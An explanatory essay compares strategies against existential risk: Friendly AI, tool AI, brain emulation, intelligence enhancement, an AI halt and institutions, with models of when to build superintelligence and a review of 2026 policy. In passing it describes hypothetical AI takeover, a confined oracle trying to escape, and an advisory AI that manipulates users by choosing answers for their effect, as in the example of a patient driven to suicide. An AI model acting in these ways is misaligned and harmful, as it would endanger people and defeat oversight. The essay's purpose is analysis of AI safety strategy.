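Suppose each century of human existence is worth *v* and carries a chance *r* of extinction. Humanity gets the value of this century with probability 1 − *r*, the value of the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the entire future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, that is only 4*v*.

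If people made this century perfectly safe but the risk then returned to 20%, they would get this century for certain, worth *v*, followed by a future worth 4*v* as before. The total would rise from 4*v* to 5*v*. At a risk of 1%, it would rise from 99*v* to 100*v*, which is the same gain of one century. However dangerous the world is, ending only this century's risk is worth at most one more century.

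This is awkward for anyone who thinks both that the danger is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad tries several ways to reconcile the two views, and most of them fail. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, starting from 20%, is worth only five-ninths of *v*. He also considers a case where later centuries are more valuable, with the tenth century worth a hundred times as much as the first. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20%, but almost 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%. The more dangerous people think the world is, the less value they should expect from making one century a little safer, because a later disaster will probably undo the benefit.

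A permanent fall in risk is another matter. If the risk dropped to 0.1% a century and stayed there, the future would be worth 999*v*. A mere 1% chance of bringing that about is worth

0.01 × (999*v* − 4*v*) ≈ 10*v*,

or ten times as much as the certainty of one perfectly safe century.

The fall in risk has to be deep as well as permanent. If a Friendly AI only halved the risk permanently, from 20% to 10%, the future would be worth 9*v*, and a 1% chance of that improvement is worth a twentieth of a century. The fall also has to come soon. Thorstad uses Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for the idea that risk is high now but will become low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table gives his values for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk otherwise stays at 20% until the perils end.

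| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend, but who will have a long and happy life if they survive it. That person has good reason to put significant resources into getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

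### Whether the safety would last

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon, and examines three reasons people give for expecting it.

One is an increase in wisdom. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks unity would help far too little, since it might make the leaders of large countries take extinction up to twenty times as seriously. If a country with 5% of the world's people became part of a single world government, its leaders would answer for twenty times as many people as before. For the two largest countries, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

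Economic growth might also reduce the danger. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a richer society cares less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so it spends more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available, but points out that consumption causes the danger in the model, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

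The last option is settling other planets, which would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risks of every kind. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that conquers the Earth and is then defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

He deliberately leaves out AI. In a footnote he mentions the argument that AI could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but says it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large exception, because if he is right that wisdom, wealth and space travel will not make the world safe soon, a Friendly AI is one of the few candidates left, and his paper strengthens the case for it.

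Bostrom thinks a Friendly AI would stay Friendly because a machine judges any proposed change to itself by the goals it already has, an argument much like Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi. But Bostrom limits the argument to machines with a definite top goal, and notes that humans may not have one. Developers train today's AI systems rather than writing a top goal into them, so it is unclear how well the argument fits these systems. The argument also covers only deliberate changes, so a machine could still damage its own goals by mistake.

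The machine must be able to keep the peace as well as stay Friendly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that the usual story of one machine dominating the world depends on very rapid progress. If superintelligence emerges slowly, rival projects have time to compete and people have time to react. He directs this argument at predictions of an AI takeover, but it counts equally against the hope of an AI protector. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he complained that defenders of the rapid story had quietly swapped it for the weaker claim that AI will go on improving. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence for the claim of very rapid progress, but little evidence that any one system will end up in charge.

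If a Friendly AI had to share power and could reduce the risk only to 5% a century, the future would be worth 19*v*, and a 1% chance of that would be worth 0.15*v* instead of 10*v*. But in Thorstad's model, even a 0.1% chance of the deep and permanent fall in risk is worth about as much as the certainty of a safe century. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing will ever make humanity safe could therefore still conclude that the remaining 1% matters most, if they are willing to act on such small chances.

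Taken at face value, the model also implies that people should take reckless bets. Carrying on forever at 20% risk a century is worth 4*v*, while building a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of making the world safe is worth about 100*v*. Almost everyone would refuse that gamble, and they would be right to, because they can take it later at better odds. So the useful comparison is between different dates for building superintelligence.

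### When to take the gamble

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk. "State risk" builds up for as long as people stay in their present situation, since every year brings another chance of nuclear war or an engineered plague. "Step risk" is the danger people face once, in passing to a new situation. The main example is building superintelligence, which may destroy everything but, if it goes well, can end the state risk. Waiting therefore exposes people to more state risk but gives researchers time to reduce the step risk.

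Let *h* be the background risk per year. The chance that humanity lasts *t* years is then *e*^(−*ht*). Let *p* be the transition risk at the time people build superintelligence. The chance of a good outcome is

*e*^(−*ht*)(1 − *p*).

Suppose that research reduces *p* by a steady proportion *s* each year. One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by *sp*. The same year brings a background catastrophe with probability *h*, but that catastrophe destroys a good future only in the cases where superintelligence would have gone well, so the cost is *h*(1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as *sp* is larger than *h*(1 − *p*). The best time to build comes when the two are equal, which is when

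*p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*s*.

Suppose the transition risk is 30% today, which is close to what Christiano's recent estimates imply, and falls by 5% of its value each year, while the background risk is 0.2% a year. Then *h*/*s* is 0.04, and people should wait until *p* has fallen to about 3.8%, which takes 41 years. Humanity has a 92% chance of lasting that long and then a 96% chance of a good transition, or about 89% overall. Building superintelligence immediately would give a 70% chance of a good transition.

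The answer changes a good deal with the inputs. The transition risk starts at 30% in every row below.

| Background risk per year (*h*) | Yearly fall in transition risk (*s*) | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 5% | 62 years | 94% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 41 years | 89% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 59 years | 74% |
| 1% | 5% | 12 years | 74% |
| 3% | 5% | none | 70% |

Two of the rows end at 74% despite very different waits, because the final chance depends only on the ratio of *h* to *s*. Halving the speed of research therefore lowers that chance as much as doubling the danger. If nobody did any useful research during the delay, *s* would be zero and there would be no reason to wait.

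McAleese (2022) guesses in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that transition risk started at 50% and that each year of research lowers it by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take roughly fifty years. The decline may not be steady, because progress could slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, or speed up as more people join and the design of the eventual superintelligence becomes clearer. War could make AI more dangerous in the meantime, and so could a stockpile of unused computing power, which would make the eventual jump in ability more abrupt.

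McAleese concludes that delay is worthwhile if it adds less than about 1% a year to the other risks. He estimates the risk from natural disasters at 0.0001% a year, far below that limit. His limit should be higher, though, because with a transition risk of 50%, half of the futures that a background catastrophe destroys would have gone badly anyway. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the background risk reaches 2% a year.

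The rule also assumes that somebody picks the date on behalf of all humanity. A government that fears losing a war has a background risk of its own. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, it will want to go ahead once the transition risk has fallen to about 17%, long before the 3.8% that suits everyone else. Good research can therefore have a bad result. Suppose a laboratory publishes a technique that cuts the transition risk from 30% to 15%. The government then starts building, and the world takes a 15% risk that it could have reduced much further by waiting.

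Whether anyone could enforce a wait of decades is part of the question of whether to halt AI instead of building Friendly AI. The rule is based only on whether humanity gets a good future, so people who mainly want to live to see that future will choose an earlier date.

### What forecasters have said about the risks

The natural part of the background risk is fairly well understood and very small. McAleese, following Ord, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about 1 in a million per century. Estimates of the human-made part rest mostly on judgement, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

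Ord's 2020 estimates are the most useful here because he compared many dangers on one scale. He put the total risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. That leaves roughly 1 in 15 for everything except AI, or about 0.07% a year, the figure in the first row of the table. On his numbers, the best wait is about sixty years. People at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100, or a little over 0.2% a year. That figure includes AI, so using it as the background risk counts AI twice and makes waiting look worse than it should. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse by 2100, but it may recover from a collapse.

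Nuclear weapons contribute less to existential risk than people tend to assume. According to Thorstad, it is increasingly agreed that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with every existing warhead would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. He argues that if the most destructive weapons in the world could not cause one, pessimists who predict that AI will must explain how.

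Forecasts for AI vary far more. McAleese reports a 2014 survey in which experts gave, on average, an 18% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe. In a later survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, cites Ord's 1 in 10 alongside Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 95%. Ord's estimate covers the whole century, including the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence, and he assumed that people would make a serious effort to prevent disaster. The survey respondents instead estimated what would happen once the machines existed. Despite these differences, all the AI estimates are far above those for asteroids or climate change, and Ord's is higher than his total for all other risks.

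The expected date of the AI danger has moved as well. The experts in the 2014 survey gave even odds of such machines by 2040. In 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2041, and Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, still described human-level AI as projected for roughly the next two decades. Christiano's recent forecast, which allows for superintelligence within a year, puts the arrival of AI well before that of the nanotechnology that worried Bostrom in 2003.

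It doesn't necessarily put AI ahead of engineered disease. Ord and the 2008 conference participants made their comparisons before AI systems like those of 2026 existed, and better AI can also help people design microbes. If it does, the background risk is rising while the wait for superintelligence gets shorter, and the old figures are a poor guide to both.

### The case that engineered microbes come first

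John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks biology is the more urgent danger and worrying about superintelligence distracts from it. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he notes that a machine with no connection to the world cannot hurt anyone. The harm comes from what an intelligence controls, such as missiles, laboratories or power grids, and people already control these "peripheral systems". He observes that Stalin was not superintelligent but could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and that Stalin could not have done so with the same brain in Switzerland.

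Sotos then argues that malicious people using narrow programs, which he calls "savants", will be able to design a civilisation-ending microbe before any superintelligence could do so for reasons of its own. A superintelligence must be better than people at nearly everything, including biology. A program that is superb at biology and mediocre at the rest is easier to build, so it should exist first.

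For example, he imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation would then have a median life of 231 years, or 23 years if there were 30,000 such biologists. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist would shorten the first figure by 28 days and the second by less than seven hours.

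People who fear superintelligence think it is more dangerous than one biologist, though. Sotos therefore also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. He replies that a world with 50,000 people capable of ending civilisation is closer and more likely than a murderous superintelligence. But adding that machine to his world of 3,000 biologists cuts the median life of civilisation from 231 years to about 13. The superintelligence is unimportant only if the number of dangerous people grows into the tens of thousands. Sotos also argues that these people will come first, but he doesn't establish by how long. If AI is improving quickly, superintelligence might follow only a year or two later.

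Sotos's numbers probably overstate the background risk relevant to the timing rule, because he counts any collapse in which humanity loses its advanced technology, even if the survivors could rebuild. If his numbers are right, though, 30,000 dangerous biologists create a background risk of 3% a year, and under the rule, superintelligence should then be built immediately, even at a 30% risk of ruin. Sotos dismisses the idea of a protective superintelligence in a footnote, as a "deus ex machina" and the height of hubris. That is a fair warning about how hard it would be to build, but it does not answer Bostrom's argument. The more dangerous biology is, the more humanity needs a protector, unless people can make biology safer in some other way.

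They may well be able to, and this is the strongest part of his case. He wants people to secure the peripheral systems themselves, as the United States has spent decades doing with the controls on its nuclear weapons. Good safeguards work against a terrorist whether or not superintelligence arrives. They might even hinder a hostile superintelligence for a while, since a machine that needs billions of doses of a virus still has to get them made. McAleese also recommends reducing every source of existential risk, because this helps whenever AI arrives.

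Biological safeguards and Friendly AI research also support each other. If safeguards cut the background risk from 3% a year to 0.2%, the best plan changes from building at once, with a 70% chance of a good outcome, to waiting 41 years, with an 89% chance. The chance rises because researchers have enough time to make the transition safe. This supports the 2011 Less Wrong thread's point that nearer disasters need solutions that do not wait for Friendly AI.

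How much this matters depends on how long superintelligence takes to arrive. If it is twenty years away, a background risk of 3% a year gives a 45% chance of disaster before it arrives, and safeguards that cut the annual risk to 0.2% would reduce that chance to 4%. If it is two years away, the same safeguards would reduce the chance of an earlier disaster only from 6% to 0.4%. In that case, the 30% risk from the transition itself is much larger than the risk of an earlier disaster.

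## Comparing Friendly AI with the rival solutions

Biological safeguards give people time, which they could use for something other than Friendly AI. They could build AI that only gives advice, copy human brains onto computers, make people smarter, ban superintelligence, or rely on better institutions. If any of these would be enough, Friendly AI is not necessary. A fair comparison has to cover what each option would secure and for how long, what conditions it depends on, and how it would fail.

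Friendly AI beats all its rivals on the first two counts, since it would protect against nearly every danger for as long as the machine lasts. Its weakness is that its builders may have to get it right the first time.

### Karnofsky's objection to Friendly AI

In 2012 Karnofsky published a critique of the Singularity Institute. He asked readers to suppose that its team had built a vastly powerful AI, written a formal argument that the AI's goal was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's ablest people check the argument. Even in this best case, he put the chance of disaster above 90% once the team switched the AI on.

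Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor, who drew a comparison with cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof was wrong or that it used the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky added other ways to fail. The programmers might define the goal exactly as they intended, but their values might turn out to be catastrophic. Or the goal might be fine, but the machine's picture of the world might contain an error that showed up only after it had changed a great deal. His underlying worry was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

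Karnofsky's 90% figure could be right even if the team is competent. Suppose that the proof, the definition, the values and the picture of the world must all be right, and that each independently has a 56% chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is then 0.56⁴, or about 10%. But with a 95% chance for each, it would be 81%, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate.

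One reader replied that not trying would be worse, because an Unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. This is a good answer if somebody will build a superintelligence anyway, since a 10% chance of success is better than 1%. But if people can refrain from building one, the answer is poor when *f*, the chance that the machine turns out Friendly, is below *s*, the chance of a good future without a superintelligence.

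Others in the discussion feared near misses, in which a machine cares about people in a slightly wrong way and might keep them alive in a world worse than extinction. A machine that cared nothing for people would probably kill them. If success is worth 100, extinction 0 and a near miss −100, then a project with a 10% chance of success and a 15% chance of a near miss has a negative expected value, though nobody has a good estimate of how likely a near miss is.

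### Tool AI

Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that advises but does not act. He used Google Maps as the model in his proposal, which a Less Wrong user reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

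Karnofsky described an "agent" and a "tool" as AIs with different instructions. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "oracle", which people usually imagined as a machine with its own goals that answers questions while confined. A tool would not try to escape, because it would not be pursuing any goal.

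He thought such an AI would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. It could help people work out how to build Friendly AI and let them test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent.

But tool AI gives no lasting protection by itself, because somebody else can put the missing instruction back. Karnofsky had considered this, and argued that anyone reckless enough to launch an agent for the sake of power would ignore Friendliness theory too, so security measures were needed to stop such people. His point against the Institute's plan is fair, but it also means his own plan works only alongside something close to a ban on powerful agents.

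Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, mainly attacked the assumption that planning is a simple calculation. Karnofsky had sketched a program that examines every possible action. Real route-finders can't do that even for roads, so they use shortcuts that find good answers rather than the best one. Yudkowsky's harder example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a solution, yet it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A machine that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, and its makers would need to understand its internal workings.

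Reporting the answer is also difficult. A chess computer's reason for a move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring plans that people can understand creates another problem, because the machine then chooses what to tell people according to how it will affect them. A reader supplied an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

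This shows that advice can be dangerous, but the example depends on a machine that selects its answers by how people will react. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to score the plan and then describe it plainly. That protects people less as plans become harder for them to understand, because approval from someone who cannot judge a plan adds little safety. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but he objected that this was far from obvious and that deciding it would take the same specialists that Friendly AI requires.

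He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. A car adjusts its stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because the delay of waiting for a person would outweigh the benefit. The software teams that now let AI write nearly all their code have made a similar choice. Karnofsky's best reply may be his remark that any route to AI that rules out a tool mode would mostly rule out Friendliness theory as well. Today's developers train their systems instead of writing the goals by hand, so neither proposal fits AI development as well as it did in 2012.

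A more modest version of the idea came from a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in the discussion below *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012). The researcher wanted to push projects that would otherwise produce an Unfriendly AI into building an oracle first. Humanity would then survive for a period in which everyone knew that superintelligence was possible and people could experiment with it. Another participant objected that an oracle is much closer to an Unfriendly AI than to a Friendly one, since somebody still has to settle the ethics. Safety rules for oracles might also convince developers that they had dealt with the problem. The plan's value depends on how long that period lasts, and it would last no more than three months if a rival could copy the oracle and turn it into an agent in that time.

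### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. If it worked, the result would be a person with a person's values, and nobody would have to write those values down.

The same Oxford researcher recommended pursuing emulation, partly because they believed nobody would finish Friendly AI in time. The advice was to concentrate on scanning, to copy whole, actual people, and to keep their surroundings and relationships as human as possible. Emulation is appealing largely because emulated researchers could work much faster than humans. In 2013 Muehlhauser guessed that very able people could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years. Emulated researchers running at 100 times normal speed (an invented figure) would do that work in 6 to 18 months. For this reason, one participant preferred emulation to come late, when computing power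 was already plentiful and the first emulations could run fast from the start.

Emulation does not stop anyone else from building an Unfriendly AI, so it provides lasting safety only if the emulated people finish Friendly AI or keep the peace themselves. A participant in *AI Risk and Opportunity* credits Carl Shulman with the idea that emulations could form a "singleton", a single decision-maker without rivals. A singleton might end the other dangers much as a Friendly AI would. It could also become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow if the wrong person were copied, or if the right person changed afterwards.

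The best-known way for the emulation plan to fail is for its research to help someone build dangerous AI first. Muehlhauser's *The AI Problem, with Solutions* (2012) asks how anyone could develop emulation without first making it possible to build dangerous AI inspired by the brain. A team might discover how the brain learns long before it could copy a particular person, and then build something with the brain's abilities but none of its values. Competition is another danger. If employers kept making more copies of whichever emulations worked hardest, the typical emulation might eventually care about little except work.

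Interest in emulation has lasted despite these problems. In its strategy update of early 2024, MIRI (2024) mentions a proposal by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, that researchers stop trying to build general AI from scratch and pursue emulation or human enhancement instead. Soares' reason was partly that regulators would struggle to tell when a new kind of mind had become safe, whereas success would be much clearer if the aim were to copy or improve a person. But nobody has emulated a human brain, and superintelligence could arrive very soon if Christiano is right. Emulation can be the crucial solution only if something delays AI for a long time.

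### Enhancing human intelligence

Making living people cleverer would avoid the problem of copying them. Muehlhauser considered this option in a 2013 post, where he assumed that within a couple of centuries the world would probably settle into one of four lasting states: Friendly AI, Unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a global government strong enough to prevent AI. He wanted Friendly AI, so he judged enhancement by whether it made that outcome more likely.

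Intelligence enhancement would matter most if Friendly AI were too hard for unenhanced people. Perhaps Friendly AI needs a large team with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 can build an Unfriendly AI by trial and error. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could work out Friendly AI if they tackled the right problems and were not in a race. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either keeps improving with IQ above about 140. He also considered reserving enhancement for Friendly AI researchers, but that looked "awfully hard" unless it had a terrible drawback that only the most committed would accept, such as a 10% chance of cancer.

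Muehlhauser thought the most important consideration was that everyone would want to be cleverer, including the people building AI. Suppose that at present speeds AI will take 30 years and the theory of Friendliness 60. If cognitive enhancement doubles the speed of both, they take 15 and 30 years, and AI still comes first. The theory of Friendliness comes first only if enhancement speeds up safety work more than twice as much as it speeds up AI, or if something else delays AI. Muehlhauser leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a slower world had better chances.

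One reader thought he should have asked how often a team that believed it had built a Friendly AI would be right, because it might get only one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares now use a similar argument on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Why would making humans smarter help?* suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might learn to notice and correct their own biases, to the point where "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

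This would answer Karnofsky's objection, since the world could rely on such a team's judgement that a machine was safe. But nobody has ever met a person like this, and Muehlhauser's point about IQ and rationality counts against expecting one. People also learn to judge their own work by making mistakes and discovering them, and the builders of a superintelligence may not be able to do that.

Yudkowsky and Soares have talked to biotechnology researchers and believe that enhancement is possible. It may still be slow, because if the method works only on embryos, the first people to benefit will need about 25 years to grow up and train. Some critics object to the aim itself, as Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* does in its title. The objection is strongest against programmes that select which children are born or pressure parents to take part, and weaker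 against a treatment that adults choose for themselves.

### Halting AI

Supporters of Friendly AI worked out long ago when they should give up on it. In a Less Wrong discussion, somebody asked what would follow if Friendly AI were impossible and an almost Friendly AI were more dangerous than ordinary AI. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor, replied that a sane version of the Singularity Institute should then work this out, publish the argument and promote a ban on AI. He regarded both Friendly AI and humanity as devices for producing good outcomes, with humanity the less efficient of the two. If building Friendly AI is harder than it would be for humanity to mature on its own, he argued, people should let the future unfold while guarding against known failures, such as AI with arbitrary goals. In the notation used above, this is the case where *f* is less than *s*.

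A halt would leave every other danger in place and postpone whatever good a superintelligence could do. It would work only if governments could agree to it, detect cheating, and keep enforcing the rules as cheating became easier.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the researcher Katja Grace, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the usual objections. On this account, campaigners would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would build advanced AI first. McAleese's worry about a stockpile of unused computing power also applies. These objections are much stronger against a halt in one country than against a worldwide halt that also covers chips and research.

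Even a worldwide ban may collapse, and whether it is worth trying depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose a ban must last 30 years, after which cleverer or better-prepared researchers can build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of going well. If the ban collapses early, the first builders will probably be careless. A pessimist thinks a superintelligence built today has a 10% chance of going well, and one built by careless people has a 5% chance. A moderate puts these chances at 70% and 40%. Ignoring all other dangers, the chance of a good outcome is as follows.

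| | Build now | Ban with a 1% chance of collapse each year | Ban with a 5% chance of collapse each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 68% | 23% |
| Moderate | 70% | 77% | 51% |

The stronger ban has a 74% chance of lasting the 30 years, and the weaker one only 21%. The pessimist should support either ban, but the moderate should support the strong one and oppose the weak one. Two people can therefore agree about how well governments enforce treaties and still disagree about whether to ask for one.

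### How the originators changed their minds

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI, it originally aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject this assumption while studying what he called the Friendly AI problem, and by about 2003 the Institute had turned to solving that problem. According to Truthdig, he said in the early 2000s that his team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010".

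From about 2006 to 2012, the Institute focused on building a community of people concerned with careful reasoning and existential risk. It then worked on the mathematical theory of goal-directed machines, and in 2017 it began a new set of engineering projects. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that these projects had "largely failed". A year later, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

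In 2023 MIRI decided to campaign for a halt. According to a later newsletter, its staff had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop. The launch of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contributed to the pessimism by making dangerous AI look nearer. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when general AI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years away. The hope came in large part from the reception of Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and from a public warning about extinction signed by the heads of the leading AI companies. By December 2024 MIRI (2024) held that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

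MIRI still holds that an Unfriendly superintelligence would be ruinous and a good one immensely valuable, and says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. It no longer assumes that present-day researchers could make a superintelligence Friendly before somebody built an Unfriendly one. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not even attempt the technical work at its current level of ability. They want a halt first, then smarter people, and only then a superintelligence. Nesov's conditional is similar but goes further, since under it, humanity would do without Friendly AI altogether if that proved easier.

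On this view, a halt and enhancement depend on each other. One reader of MIRI's update asked why persuading governments should come before speeding up enhancement, given that enhancement was the way out. The likely answer is that if AI is a few years away and enhanced researchers are decades away, a breakthrough in enhancement would be useless without a halt, while a halt would help even before anyone knew how to end it.

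The people most committed to building Friendly AI gave up. This counts against the project, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could succeed, because few people had worked on the problem in MIRI's way. A reader of the update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, and compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein. Progress can look impossible until someone drops a mistaken assumption. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who dissented in a note to the update, thought MIRI would contribute more through research in the medium to long term than through public campaigning.

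### How feasible a halt looks in late 2026

The most direct proposal in the United States is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence worldwide.

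The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the usual definition. The bill would also ban Friendly AI, because it makes no exception for systems with good goals. That suits people who want a lasting ban, but MIRI's plan needs a way to end the halt.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which removes one obstacle. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or a veto override, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

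Three other bills are less sweeping. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for testing advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a slowdown, because it would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, the closed loop that Narayanan also wants governments to regulate.

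The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would almost immediately give the government emergency powers to halt a project, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Christiano is right about the next year, those measures could easily come too late.

Companies could also slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

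In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He gave better security and alignment as the main reasons and said no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety.

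Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. Restricting the research itself would have a larger effect. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress.

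Amodei points out that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so without an agreement they can delay for roughly that long at most. If the transition risk is 30% and research removes 5% of it each year, a full year's delay lowers the risk only to 28.5%. To get it down to 5%, researchers would have to remove five-sixths of the risk in that year. Amodei's essay suggests that he expects fairly quick success, perhaps with AI doing much of the safety research. Lifland does not think a year or two will be enough, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If China proved determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

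A worldwide halt is no longer a fringe proposal, but it is still far from happening. Washington and Beijing have taken a first step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. An enforceable ban would need inspections and limits on computing power that neither government has accepted. MIRI's fallback is to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects quickly if leaders later decide they must. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would be part of such a switch.

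### Leaving the future to human institutions

A permanent ban would leave the future to human institutions, which some people would prefer anyway. Better government, science and public debate help a little against every danger, and people can correct their mistakes as they go. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI lacked that chance for correction. In 2013 Muehlhauser listed better political and scientific institutions among the ways to help the world handle AI wisely. The Oxford researcher in *AI Risk and Opportunity* thought that improving institutions' judgment was harder than improving individuals' judgment, but more important.

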